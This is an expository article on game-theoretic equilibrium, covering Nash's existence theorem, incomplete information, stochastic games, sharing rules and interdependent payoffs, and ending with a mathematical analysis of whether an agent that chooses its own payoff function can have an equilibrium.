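# Equilibrium when one agent both plays the game and sets the payoff

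## What an equilibrium is and what it takes as given

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one player's choice depends on what other players choose, such as elections, wage bargaining, auctions and arms races. Its central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player has reason to change their choice if the others keep theirs. To find an equilibrium, a theorist needs to know what each player wants, which standard game theory treats as settled before anyone acts. A payoff function represents what a player wants by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that player prefers.

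Agents can sometimes change their own payoff functions. For example, people cultivate tastes, and legislatures amend the rules under which they legislate. In the extreme case, an agent chooses both its act and the standard by which the act is scored, and there is an argument that such an agent has no equilibrium. Whether the argument is right depends on what the definition of equilibrium, and the theorems about it, require of a payoff function.

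### A game with numbers

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game by a set of players, a finite set of acts for each player (called "pure strategies"), and a payoff function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of acts. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) starts instead from each player's ranking of the combinations and treats the payoff function as a numerical record of that ranking. An act is a best reply if no other available act gives the player a higher payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts, one per player, in which each act is a best reply to the rest.

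The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in a robbery but can prove only a lesser crime. If both confess to the robbery, each gets six years. If one confesses and the other keeps quiet, the first goes free and the second gets seven years. If both keep quiet, each gets one year. Osborne and Rubinstein count payoffs as years of freedom out of the next seven, with player 1's number first:

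| | Player 2 keeps quiet | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps quiet** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 keeps quiet, player 1 gets 7 by confessing and 6 by keeping quiet. If player 2 confesses, player 1 gets 1 by confessing and 0 by keeping quiet. Confessing is player 1's best reply either way, and the same holds for player 2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would prefer that neither did.

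Each step of that check compares two values of the same player's payoff function. Player 1 considers what a different act would bring, while player 2's act and player 1's own ranking of outcomes stay fixed.

### What the numbers stand for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a combination of acts may lead to money, winning or feeling guilty, and that the payoff function represents the player's evaluation of the whole consequence. A payoff therefore need not equal years of freedom. Osborne and Rubinstein note that some people would feel enough guilt at betraying a silent partner to prefer that both keep quiet. Suppose this guilt lowers the payoff from betrayal by two units, so that the 7s in the table become 5s even though the prison sentences stay the same. Keeping quiet is then the best reply to keeping quiet (6 against 5), so mutual silence is an equilibrium.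 Mutual confession remains one too, since 1 is still greater than 0.

The gap between points and payoffs shows up in experiments. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Each receives the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, $5 passes from the person who named the higher to the person who named the lower. If dollars are all that matter, the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, because from any higher tie each player gains by going one dollar lower. Among 21,000 game theory students whose answers Osborne and Rubinstein report, 22% chose 180 and 43% chose 300. One explanation they offer is that many of the students cared about more than the dollars, some disliking a small gain at another person's expense. With preferences like that, both naming 300 can be an equilibrium. (It is only one explanation. People also misjudge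 what others will do.)

Some theorists go further and define the payoff by behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces this to the economist Paul Samuelson, whose followers define an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. The definition is deliberately circular, so no observation could refute the theory. If an agent makes a surprising choice, it shows only that the modeller assigned the wrong payoffs.

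Some changes to a player's payoff numbers don't affect that player's best replies. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 7, 6, 1, 0 with 100, 12, 3, −5 changes no best reply. When outcomes depend on chance, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

### Nash's existence theorem

Some games have no equilibrium unless players can randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins differ and player 2 wins if they match. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Whatever the two show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The game does have an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each act. If each player shows heads half the time, neither can do better by changing. Osborne and Rubinstein interpret these probabilities as shares of a large population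 in which half the members always show heads and the other half always show tails.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. In his 1951 proof, he constructs a rule that adjusts any combination of mixed strategies towards acts that would give a higher payoff, then shows that the rule leaves some combination unchanged. Write *s* for a combination of mixed strategies, *p*(*s*) for one player's payoff from it, and *p*(*a*; *s*) for that player's payoff from switching to the pure act *a* while the others keep playing as in *s*.

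1. Nash extends the payoff function from pure acts to mixed ones by averaging. The probabilities vary from one combination to the next, but the table of numbers being averaged is the same throughout.
2. For each act he computes the gain from switching to it, max(0, *p*(*a*; *s*) − *p*(*s*)). Both terms come from one payoff function. If switching acts also switched the function, the subtraction would set a number on one scale against a number on another.
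3. He then shifts probability towards the acts with gains. The new probability of *a* is its old probability plus its gain, divided by one plus the sum of that player's gains. This adjustment is continuous (small changes in *s* produce small changes in the result) because the averaged payoffs vary smoothly with the probabilities. A table whose entries jumped as the probabilities moved could break this step.
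4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem now applies. A continuous map from a region of this shape (closed, bounded and without holes) into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Payoffs play no part in this step.
5. It remains to show that an unmoved point is an equilibrium. Among the acts a player uses with positive probability, at least one pays no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. Its probability can stay the same only if the divisor is 1, which means that all the player's gains are zero and no switch would help. The step relies on *p*(*s*) being an average of the payoffs of the acts in use, so a single function has to score them all.

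In matching pennies, suppose the rule is applied when both players are certain to show heads. Player 1 would gain 1 from switching to tails, so the rule raises Player 1's probability of tails from 0 to (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or one half. Player 2 is already winning, so Player 2's strategy does not change in this step. The only combination of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged is the one in which both players show heads half the time and tails half the time. Nash's argument establishes that such a combination exists, which is a weaker claim than that players will reach it by repeated adjustment.

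An earlier and shorter proof rests on the same assumption. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered games in which "a definite set of payments" corresponds to each combination of pure strategies. In his terms, one combination counters another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. To prove that one exists, he used Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send a point to a set of points. The theorem requires that if a sequence of combinations approaches *P*, and combinations that counter them approach *Q*, then *Q* counters *P*. Nash derived this from the continuity of the payoff functions.

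### Infinitely many acts, and a single player

Prices, locations and amounts of effort come in a continuum, so Nash's theorem for finite games does not cover them. The standard extension is the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem. In the form set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, a game has an equilibrium without any mixing if it meets these conditions:

- Each player's set of acts is non-empty and compact. In ordinary space, compact means bounded and including its own edges.
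- Each set of acts is convex, so that anything between two available acts is also available.
- Each payoff function is continuous in everybody's acts together.
- Each payoff function is quasi-concave in the player's own act, meaning that the acts which reach any given payoff level form a convex set. If two acts are good enough, so is everything between them.

Without quasi-concavity or convexity, an equilibrium still exists in mixed strategies if the sets of acts are compact and the payoffs are continuous. *Game Theory* (Zheng 2021) sketches a proof that replaces the continuum of acts with a finite grid, applies Nash's theorem, and refines the grid until the equilibria converge.

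Continuity is the condition that economic examples most often break. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, describes a small case due to the mathematician Maurice Sion. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets 1 by choosing 0 when player 2's number is at most one half, or by choosing 1 when player 2's number is above one half, and otherwise gets 0. Player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's. The other conditions all hold, but player 1 can always answer player 2 so as to get 1, and player 2 can always answer player 1 so as to hold him to 0, so no pair of pure choices is stable. (Mixing repairs this one: player 1 tosses a coin between 0 and 1, and player 2 between a low number and a high one.)

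A game that fails an existence condition can still have an equilibrium. Suppose two firms sell the same good and all customers buy from the cheaper one. If production costs 0.2 per unit and the rival charges 0.5, then 0.49 is a good reply, 0.499 is a better one, and no price is best. Osborne and Rubinstein show that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both firms price at cost. Reny reviews weaker conditions that cover such cases. One pair requires that each player can nearly secure their current payoff even if the others change their strategies slightly, and that whenever one player's payoff drops abruptly at a limit, another's rises.

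With one player, there are no other acts to hold fixed, so Nash's condition requires only that the chosen act's payoff be at least as high as that of any other available act. An equilibrium is then simply a maximum. Some writers would not call this a game, though the label makes no difference here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires two or more players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "parametric" for choices such as kicking a rock, which has no plans of its own.

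For a single agent with a given payoff function, the question is whether a maximum exists and which acts attain it. A maximum always exists if there are finitely many acts, because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. If there are infinitely many, it is enough that the set of acts is compact and the payoff function is continuous, by a theorem of Weierstrass. Continuity can be weakened to upper semicontinuity, which is what Reny's condition on abrupt drops becomes for one player. This means the payoff may jump up at a point but may not fall there below the values leading to it. For example, an agent that chooses a number from 0 to 1 and gets that number as its payoff, except that choosing 1 gives 0, has no best act. If choosing 1 gives 5 instead, the payoff jumps up at 1, and 1 is the best act.

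An agent acting alone gains nothing by randomising, because the expected payoff of a lottery over acts is an average of their payoffs and so cannot exceed the highest of them. Randomising gave matching pennies an equilibrium because each player had an opponent who could exploit a predictable choice.

Which acts maximize the payoff depends entirely on the payoff function. If the function ranks tea above coffee, tea is the maximizing choice. A constant function gives every act the same number, so every act maximizes it.

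### Players and referees

In all these examples, players choose acts and a referee fixes how those acts are scored. In the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects are the players and the court that sets the sentences is the referee. In the traveler's dilemma, the referee is whoever wrote the compensation rule. Nash mentions a related figure, an umpire who enforces the agreements that coalitions make in cooperative games. In the standard model such a figure has no payoff and makes no move, and the scoring rule is complete before play begins.

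A referee may have the power to change the points attached to an act, or the deeper power to change the player's payoff function over whole outcomes, which determines what the player counts as better. A court has only the first power, because it controls years in prison but a suspect who hates prison will hate it whatever the sentence. A student who marks her own chemistry exam can give herself full marks, but whether that is a success for her depends on whether she wanted the marks or to learn chemistry. If she could also choose which of the two to want, she would have the second power.

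### Three things "no well-defined equilibrium" can mean

The phrase covers three different failures, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

*Non-existence* means that the problem is well posed but has no solution. An agent that may name any whole number, and whose payoff is the number it names, has no best act, since there is always a larger number. Matching pennies with only pure strategies also has no equilibrium. The usual remedy is to change the set of acts, by capping the numbers or letting the players mix.

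*Indeterminacy* means that so many choices solve the problem that the solution rules out little or nothing. Nash gives a game in which each player's payoff, 1 or 0, depends only on what the other player does. Since neither player can affect their own payoff, every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, from the pair that gives both players 1 to the pair that gives both 0. The constant payoff function is the one-player version. Milder cases are common. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. He calls this game "unsolvable" even though it has three equilibria, because players who follow different equilibria may get −10. Theorists respond by looking for a reason to expect one equilibrium in particular, such as a shared convention.

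An *ill-posed problem* omits something needed to define a solution, as when someone asks which act is best without supplying a payoff function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example while building up its account of utility. A fugitive must cross one of three bridges, and a hunter waits with a gun at one of them. The first bridge is otherwise safe, rocks fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. Four of the nine cells in the payoff table contain question marks, because the rocks or cobras might kill the fugitive and the table does not yet record how likely that is or how to value the risk. Best replies cannot be found until those cells are filled, but it would be a mistake to report that the game "has no equilibrium". The encyclopedia's story gives a 10% risk of death from the rocks and 20% from the cobras. If both sides care only about whether the fugitive lives,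 his missing payoffs are 0.9 for the rocky bridge and 0.8 for the cobra bridge. The game then has one equilibrium, in which he survives about 60% of the time and takes the cobra bridge more often than either of the others.

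## Payoffs that vary and still leave a game with an equilibrium

Payoffs vary in many ordinary situations. A firm may not know its rival's costs, catches may shrink as a lake runs out of fish, and an auction may have no rule for who wins a tie. People also care how well others are doing, so one person's payoff can depend on another's. Game theorists have a standard method for each case, and each method gives a payoff function that stays the same while the players compare their acts.

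### Payoffs that players do not know

Suppose a firm (the entrant) is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) already serves. The incumbent has either low costs or high costs. It knows which, but the entrant does not. While the entrant decides, the incumbent sets either a low price or a high one. The entrant gets 3 if it enters against a high price, −2 if it enters against a low price, and 0 if it stays out. The incumbent's payoffs are:

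| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Low costs, low price** | 2 | 5 |
| **Low costs, high price** | 1 | 4 |
| **High costs, low price** | −1 | 2 |
| **High costs, high price** | 1 | 4 |

The incumbent does better to set a low price if its costs are low, whatever the entrant does, and a high price if they are high. The entrant should therefore stay out if the incumbent's costs are low and enter if they are high. But it doesn't know which, so its best reply isn't defined yet.

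The difficulty grows if neither firm knows the other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, pointed out that player 1's choice then depends on what she expects player 2's payoff function to be, on what she expects player 2 to expect about hers, and so on without end. His solution avoids this regress by moving the uncertainty into the rules of the game:

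1. For each player, collect everything that the others may not know, such as costs, tastes, resources and beliefs. Each possible combination is a *type* of that player.
2. Write each player's payoff as *V*(*s*; *c*), where *s* lists everybody's acts and *c* lists everybody's types. The types may be private, but all the players know the function *V*.
3. Suppose that a lottery draws the types before anyone acts. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, but each player sees only their own type.

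The game now has fixed and known rules, but the players do not see the full result of an opening chance move. If the lottery gives low costs with probability 0.5, entering is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to the entrant, which is better than staying out. If the probability is 0.7, entering is worth −0.5 and the entrant stays out. The game has exactly one equilibrium in either case. More generally, a strategy in such a game specifies an action for each type the player might be. If there are finitely many types and actions, there are finitely many strategies, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

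The same method covers ignorance about other parts of a game. If a player doesn't know whether a rival has a weapon, Harsanyi treats the weapon as available either way, but gives a rival who lacks it a payoff so low for using it that the rival would never choose to. Players can also be unsure of their own payoffs. Harsanyi averages over anything that nobody knows, using each player's own probabilities, so a firm that thinks an act is equally likely to earn 2 or 6 values it at 4.

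The method requires every player's beliefs to follow from one underlying probability distribution. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi calls games that meet this condition "consistent" and those that don't "inconsistent". An inconsistent game can't be reduced to a single opening lottery that everyone accepts.

It also matters that chance draws the incumbent's type. A low-cost incumbent chooses the best price given its costs, but it never chooses between having low costs and having high costs, so the payoffs of its two types need no common scale. Multiplying all the low-cost incumbent's payoffs in the table by 10 would change nobody's best reply.

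### Payoffs that depend on a changing state

In other games, what the players do now affects the payoffs available later. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to model this, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the version that *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* sets out, the game is always in one of finitely many states. A reward function *r*(*state*, *acts*) gives each player a payoff at each step, and a second function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the acts. Each player maximizes the sum of their rewards, discounted by a factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) for every step of delay.

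For example, suppose two people fish in the same lake every season. While the lake is full, their payoffs for a season are:

| | Player 2 fishes lightly | Player 2 fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fishes lightly** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Player 1 fishes heavily** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both fish lightly, the lake stays full. If either fishes heavily, the lake is sparse from the next season on, and each player then gets 1 per season whatever they do. Let γ be 0.5, so that a payoff next season counts half as much as the same payoff now.

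If there were only one season, heavy fishing would be the best reply to either act, but this changes over many seasons. Let *v* be the value to one player of a full lake that both fish lightly. That player gets 4 now and faces the same situation next season, weighted by γ = 0.5, so *v* = 4 + 0.5*v* and *v* = 8. A player who switches to heavy fishing gets 6 now and 1 in every later season. The later payoffs are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so switching is worth 7 in total, and light fishing is a best reply to light fishing. Heavy fishing by both is also an equilibrium, because one light fisher can't save the lake. If γ is 0.2 instead, light fishing is worth 5 and switching is worth 6.25, so only the heavy equilibrium remains.

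Here the players' actions change the payoffs of later actions. Fishing heavily while the other player fishes lightly earns 6 when the lake is full and 1 when it is sparse, and the players' fishing determines the lake's later state. Equilibrium is still well defined because the reward function covers both states from the start and the discounted sum puts every season's payoff on the same scale.

The equation for *v* defines *v* partly in terms of itself, and it has a solution because γ is below 1. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, with the error halving each time. If γ were 1, the equation would be *v* = 4 + *v*, which no number satisfies.

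Shapley kept total payoffs finite by giving the game a positive chance of stopping at every step. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains that he studied two players with directly opposed interests and finitely many states and actions. He proved that every such game has a value, meaning an average payoff that player 1 can secure and player 2 can prevent her from exceeding. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. A. M. Fink later proved that equilibria of this kind also exist in games with more players whose interests need not be directly opposed.

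The existence of an equilibrium is harder to prove when the game has no discounting and no chance of stopping. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, showed that undiscounted two-player zero-sum games have a value if they have finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many, a long-run value may not exist even if the game is continuous and compact. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) includes a simple example of such a game, whose discounted values do not converge as the players become more patient.

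### Payoffs left open at some outcomes

A description of a situation sometimes leaves open who gets what at certain outcomes. Theorists usually pick a rule for those outcomes before looking for an equilibrium. *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules* (Simon and Zame, 1990) instead makes the rule part of the solution. Its solutions pair a sharing rule, which settles the open payoffs, with strategies that are best replies to one another under that rule.

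Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, work through Simon and Zame's example of two psychologists on a highway that runs from 0 to 4. One can open an office anywhere in California, from 0 to 3, and the other anywhere in Oregon, from 3 to 4. Clients go to the nearer office, and each psychologist's payoff is the length of highway served. If the offices are at *x* and *y*, with *x* below *y*, the Californian serves everything up to the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2, and the Oregonian serves the rest. If both choose the border at 3, distance doesn't determine who gets which clients.

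An even split of 2 each leaves the game with no equilibrium. The Oregonian always does best at the border. The Californian then gets 2.95 from an office at 2.9 and 2.995 from one at 2.99, but only 2 from one at the border, 3. Any location short of the border is worse than one slightly closer to it, and randomizing over locations doesn't create an equilibrium either.

Suppose that a tie gives each player the length of highway in their own state, which is 3 for the Californian and 1 for the Oregonian. The Californian can't do better than 3, and the Oregonian would get less than 1 by moving away from the border. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to put their offices at 3.

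A sharing rule can change payoffs only where the payoff function jumps, and there it can assign only the original payoffs, payoffs that nearby outcomes approach, or averages of these. In the highway example, the Californian's share of a tie can therefore be anything from 2 to 3, but only a share of exactly 3 produces an equilibrium. If the share were 2.9, for instance, the Californian would do better by moving the office to position 2.9, which earns 2.95.

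Simon and Zame proved that their model always has a solution if players can use mixed strategies. Bich and Laraki (2015), in *Abstract Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules*, restate the model by giving each outcome a set of possible payoffs, from which the sharing rule selects one. For a solution to be guaranteed, the sets of acts must be compact, the possible payoffs must be bounded, and any average of two possible payoffs at an outcome must also be possible there. In addition, if possible payoffs at a series of outcomes approach some number, that number must be possible at the outcome the series approaches. Bich and Laraki (2017) proved that a solution exists without mixed strategies if the original payoffs are also quasi-concave and the sets of acts are convex.

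Their 2015 paper also gives an example of what happens if the gap stays open. Two players choose numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ from 0 to 1. Player 2 does best when the numbers add up to 1. Player 1's payoff is 1 − *x*₁(1 − *x*₂), so she does best with 0 unless player 2 chooses 1, in which case every number above 0 gives her exactly 1. In the only possible equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1, but that is the one outcome with an open payoff, where player 1 may get either 1 or −1.

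If nothing settles whether the open payoff is 1 or −1, player 1 would rather choose 0.01 and be sure of getting 1, so there is no equilibrium. A rule that sets the payoff at either value completes the description of the game, but the candidate is an equilibrium only if the value is 1, and with −1 the game has none.

### A referee as part of the solution

Simon and Zame show that a theorist can solve for the referee's scoring rule and the players' strategies together, without fixing the rule first. Their referee, however, has limited power and no interests of its own.

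Whether a game has an equilibrium without mixing can depend on the rule for settling ties. Suppose two people bid for an object worth 0.8 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If a coin toss settles ties, there is no equilibrium without mixing, because the first bidder wants to outbid the second by as little as possible, and there is no smallest bid that does so. If ties go to the person who values the object more, both can bid 0.5 in equilibrium. The first bidder wins and gains 0.3, and the second would gain nothing by bidding higher.

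An auction designer who knows the two values could write that rule. Bich and Laraki also describe a method from the economists Eric Maskin and John Riley that gets the same result without that knowledge. People who tie for the highest bid enter a second auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best policy in such an auction, so the person with the higher value wins. The sharing rule then represents a second stage of the game that the original model left out.

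The theorem does not show that a referee with a stake in the outcome would pick a rule that gives an equilibrium. In the highway example, the Oregonian gets 2 from a tie under the even split and only 1 under the rule that gives an equilibrium. If she wrote the tie rule and considered only her share of a tie, she would choose the even split, and the game would have no equilibrium.

The result is also informative only because the gaps in the payoffs are small. If every payoff at every outcome were left open, a constant payoff function would always give a solution, but an indeterminate one.

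Even when the rule is part of the solution, players take it as given when they compare acts. The same 3–1 rule determines the Californian's payoff from an office at 3 and from every alternative location. If changing acts also changed the rule, the player would face a different problem.

### Payoffs that depend on other players' payoffs

People often care how others are doing as well as what they do. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2018) study games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other players' payoffs. Another player's gain can raise or lower a player's own payoff, and feelings need not be involved. For example, one firm's profits can raise national income and so raise demand for what other firms sell.

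Suppose player 1 has chosen an act that is worth 3 to her by itself. She also gets a fraction *a* of player 2's payoff, and he gets a fraction *b* of hers:

*u*₁ = 3 + *a*·*u*₂

*u*₂ = *b*·*u*₁

If *a* = *b* = 0.5, substituting the second equation into the first gives *u*₁ = 3 + 0.25*u*₁, so *u*₁ = 4 and *u*₂ = 2. Calculating the values in rounds gives the same answer. If *u*₁ starts at 3, *u*₂ is 1.5. That raises *u*₁ to 3.75, which raises *u*₂ to 1.875, and the values converge to 4 and 2.

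If *a* = *b* = 1, the equations give *u*₁ = 3 + *u*₁, which is a contradiction. The rounds go 3, 6, 9 and so on without limit. The players' actions are clear, but no payoffs satisfy the equations, so the problem is ill-posed before anyone looks for a best reply.

Two related cases fail in different ways. If *a* = *b* = 1 and the 3 is replaced by 0, the equations hold whenever the two payoffs are equal, so 7 and 7 is a solution, as is −7 and −7. If *a* = *b* = 2 and the 3 is restored, the only solution is −1 and −2. It is strange for both payoffs to be negative when the two people wish each other well and one of them has something good, and working in rounds from 3 never reaches this solution.

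Ray and Vohra exclude all of these cases with a condition they call coherence. For every combination of acts, it requires that:

- the equations have exactly one solution, and
- there is a bound beyond which the equations pull payoffs back. If the largest payoff (ignoring its sign) is above the bound, putting the payoffs into the right-hand sides produces a smaller largest payoff.

The case *a* = *b* = 0.5 meets both requirements. In a coherent game, each combination of acts has its own definite payoffs, and the result is an ordinary game. If player 1 chose between an act worth 3 to her by itself and one worth 1, the equations would give her payoffs of 4 and about 1.33, so the first act is her best reply.

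Ray and Vohra's main theorem applies to coherent games in which payoffs vary continuously with other players' payoffs. With three or more players, the equations must also stay coherent when some players' payoffs are held at fixed numbers. In every equilibrium of such a game, even if the players hate each other, no other combination of acts would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

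The prisoner's dilemma is an obvious test, because both suspects would be better off if neither confessed. It is possible to write its payoffs in Ray and Vohra's form. In the table from the previous section, keeping quiet gives a suspect 6 when the other's payoff is 6 and 0 when it is 7. Confessing gives 7 when the other's payoff is 0 and 1 when it is 1. But no continuous function that fits these numbers can be coherent:

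1. Suppose it were coherent. Ray and Vohra prove that a player can then test a change of act while treating the other's payoff as fixed, and will reach the right verdict on whether the change helps. Mutual confession is an equilibrium, so keeping quiet can't give a suspect more than 1 when the other's payoff is 1.
2. If the other's payoff were extremely low, the bound would make the payoff from keeping quiet higher than the other's.
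3. By continuity, there is a number *e*, no greater than 1, for which keeping quiet gives a suspect exactly *e* when the other's payoff is *e*.
4. By symmetry, *e* and *e* is a solution when both keep quiet. But 6 and 6 is also a solution, so the payoffs are not unique.

This is not a defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs come directly from the acts. A suspect in that game cares about what the other does, and the other's payoff is only a stand-in for that act. Ray and Vohra therefore recommend coherence only for some games whose payoffs actually depend on one another, and they note that mutual affection might reasonably have more than one solution.

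### A test for payoffs that vary

These cases can be sorted by whether the variation can be written as an argument (an input) of one fixed function. With unknown payoffs, the input is the players' types, and in a stochastic game it is the state. A contract that promises a payment can enter through the size of the payment. With interdependent payoffs, coherence lets a theorist solve the equations in advance and obtain a function of the acts alone. Simon and Zame's games have one fixed function only once a sharing rule is in place, because before that there are many candidates.

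The test is too easy to pass if any function is allowed. Suppose someone who loves tea gets 1 from tea and 0 from coffee, and someone who loves coffee gets the reverse. One table can hold all these numbers, with drink and taste as inputs. For a person whose taste is fixed, the table gives the right drink, and multiplying the coffee lover's numbers by 10 doesn't change that choice.

If the person could also choose the taste, the multiplication would matter, because loving coffee and drinking it would score 10, while loving tea and drinking it would score 1. But the factor of 10 is only a change of units, so it gives no reason to prefer one taste to the other.

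In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect the state, so the model has to specify how payoffs in different states compare. The two-state example in *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* uses a scaling factor to link the payoffs in the two states. In the fishing example, raising the sparse-lake payoff from 1 to 10 would make heavy fishing worth 16 against a light fisher, compared with 8 for light fishing.

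The test therefore requires a fixed function whose values are comparable across every input that the player's own choice can change. A table that lists a person's possible tastes without a common scale is still a collection of separate payoff functions.

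## The argument that an agent which scores itself has no equilibrium

Suppose one agent is both player and referee, and chooses its act together with the payoff function that scores the act. It seems to have no fixed function left by which to compare its options. The argument that it therefore has no equilibrium runs as follows:

1. An optimizer takes a payoff function as its input and returns the acts that score highest.
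2. An equilibrium is relative to that input, since a best reply under one payoff function may not be a best reply under another.
3. An agent that is also the referee chooses the input.
4. So nothing remains to rank the agent's choices, and it has no equilibrium.

The argument is informal, not an established theorem. Its conclusion could mean that no equilibrium exists, that the equilibrium is indeterminate, or that the problem is ill-posed. Which of these follows, if any, depends on what it means to choose the input.

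### Optimizers and their inputs

Mathematicians write what an optimizer does as "argmax", which takes a payoff function *u* and returns the set of all acts that maximize it. An optimizer is therefore itself a function of payoff functions. If act A scores 0.8 and act B scores 0.3, argmax returns A. If the scores are swapped, it returns B, and if they are equal, it returns both.

An agent that always does A, whatever the scores, gains and loses nothing by rewriting them, so the argument concerns only agents whose choices depend on their payoff function. For those agents, its first two steps are hard to dispute, because no act is best under every payoff function when more than one is available.

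The first problem is in the third step. When an agent chooses its own payoff function, each of its options is a pair (*a*, *u*) of an act and a function. To choose among these pairs, an optimizer needs a payoff function *W* that scores them. The agent's power as referee to set *u* does not imply that it can also set *W*. The conclusion that nothing ranks the agent's choices holds only if there is no *W*.

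### Two acts and a free choice of scores

An agent can produce a careful piece of work, A, or a careless one, B. Its current payoff function gives A 0.8 and B 0.3. The agent chooses A or B and also chooses a new pair of scores, written with A's score first, so choosing (0.8, 0.3) leaves the current function in place.

Suppose that the agent judges each option by the function it has chosen, so that *W*(*a*, *u*) = *u*(*a*), and that scores can't exceed 1. Doing A with the scores (1, 0) and doing B with the scores (0, 1) are each worth 1, the maximum. Some other options are worse, such as A with the scores (0.9, 0.2), which is worth 0.9. But each act is part of a best option, so the solution doesn't determine which act the agent should do. The incumbent scores don't affect this indeterminacy. The result would be the same if careless work had started at 0.8 and careful work at 0.3.

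Even here the agent relies on a fixed standard, that a higher number is better whichever function it comes from, so the answer depends on units, as with the choice between loving tea and loving coffee. If the agent can only keep its current scores or switch to (0.5, 0.9), it switches and does B. If the alternative scores are halved to (0.25, 0.45), it keeps its current function and does A.

If there is no cap on scores, the agent has no best option, because it could always have given its act a higher score. The same happens if scores can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. In both cases *W* still gives every option a number, but no equilibrium exists.

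Suppose instead that the agent judges its options by the incumbent function. Doing A is then worth 0.8 and doing B is worth 0.3, whatever scores the agent writes down. A wins, and the agent's freedom as referee is idle. All the options that include A tie with one another, but they differ only in scores that have no effect. (The scores would matter if they guided the agent's later acts, because the incumbent function could then rank them by the acts they led to.)

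The last possibility is that the agent has no standard for judging its options. Then we can't say whether A with the scores (1, 0) is better than B with the scores (0, 1) until someone supplies *W*, so the problem is ill-posed. This differs from a tie, in which *W* exists and gives both options the same number.

The example therefore covers every failure that "no equilibrium" could mean, and one case with no failure. The agent has the same acts and the same power to rewrite its scores in every case, and only the cap and the standard for judging pairs differ.

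### Charging for changes to the scores

Rewriting a payoff function may take time, effort or money. Suppose that the agent pays *c* for each unit by which it changes a score, that scores can't exceed 1, and that the agent otherwise judges each option by the function it has chosen. It never pays to change the score of the act it doesn't do. If the agent raises the score of the act it does by *x*, the option is worth

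incumbent score + *x* − *cx* = incumbent score + (1 − *c*)*x*.

The most it can raise the score is 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B.

| Charge per unit (*c*) | Best total with A | Best total with B | A's score in the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | anything from 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.8 |

The agent chooses A under any charge above 0, because B needs a larger change to reach the top score and so loses more to the charge. But the agent still inflates A's score to 1 whenever *c* is below 1, since each unit of score then adds more than the charge takes away. Preventing this inflation requires a larger charge.

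By contrast, a flat fee of 0.2 or less leaves A and B tied. Suppose any change to the agent's function, however large, lowers its score by 0.1. Both acts can then reach 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 that A scores under the incumbent function. If the fee is above 0.2, A is still worth 0.8 without any rewriting, and B is worth less.

The charge per unit breaks the tie because it depends on how far each new score is from the incumbent one. If the incumbent scores were swapped, the same charge would select B. The charge makes *W* depend on the incumbent function again, but only as long as the agent can't rewrite the charge. If the agent could set *c* to 0 without being charged for it, the tie would return.

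Charges don't always produce a best option when scores have no cap. With a charge of 0.5 per unit, every extra unit of score adds 0.5 to the total, so the agent can always do better. There is a best option if the charge rises faster than the score. For example, if the charge is the square of the change, the agent does best to raise its score by 0.5, for a charge of 0.25. After the charge, A is worth 1.05 and B is worth 0.55.

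### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, and these could serve as the outer standard instead of the incumbent function. For instance, a perfectionist ranks careful work above careless work but may wish she cared less about the difference.

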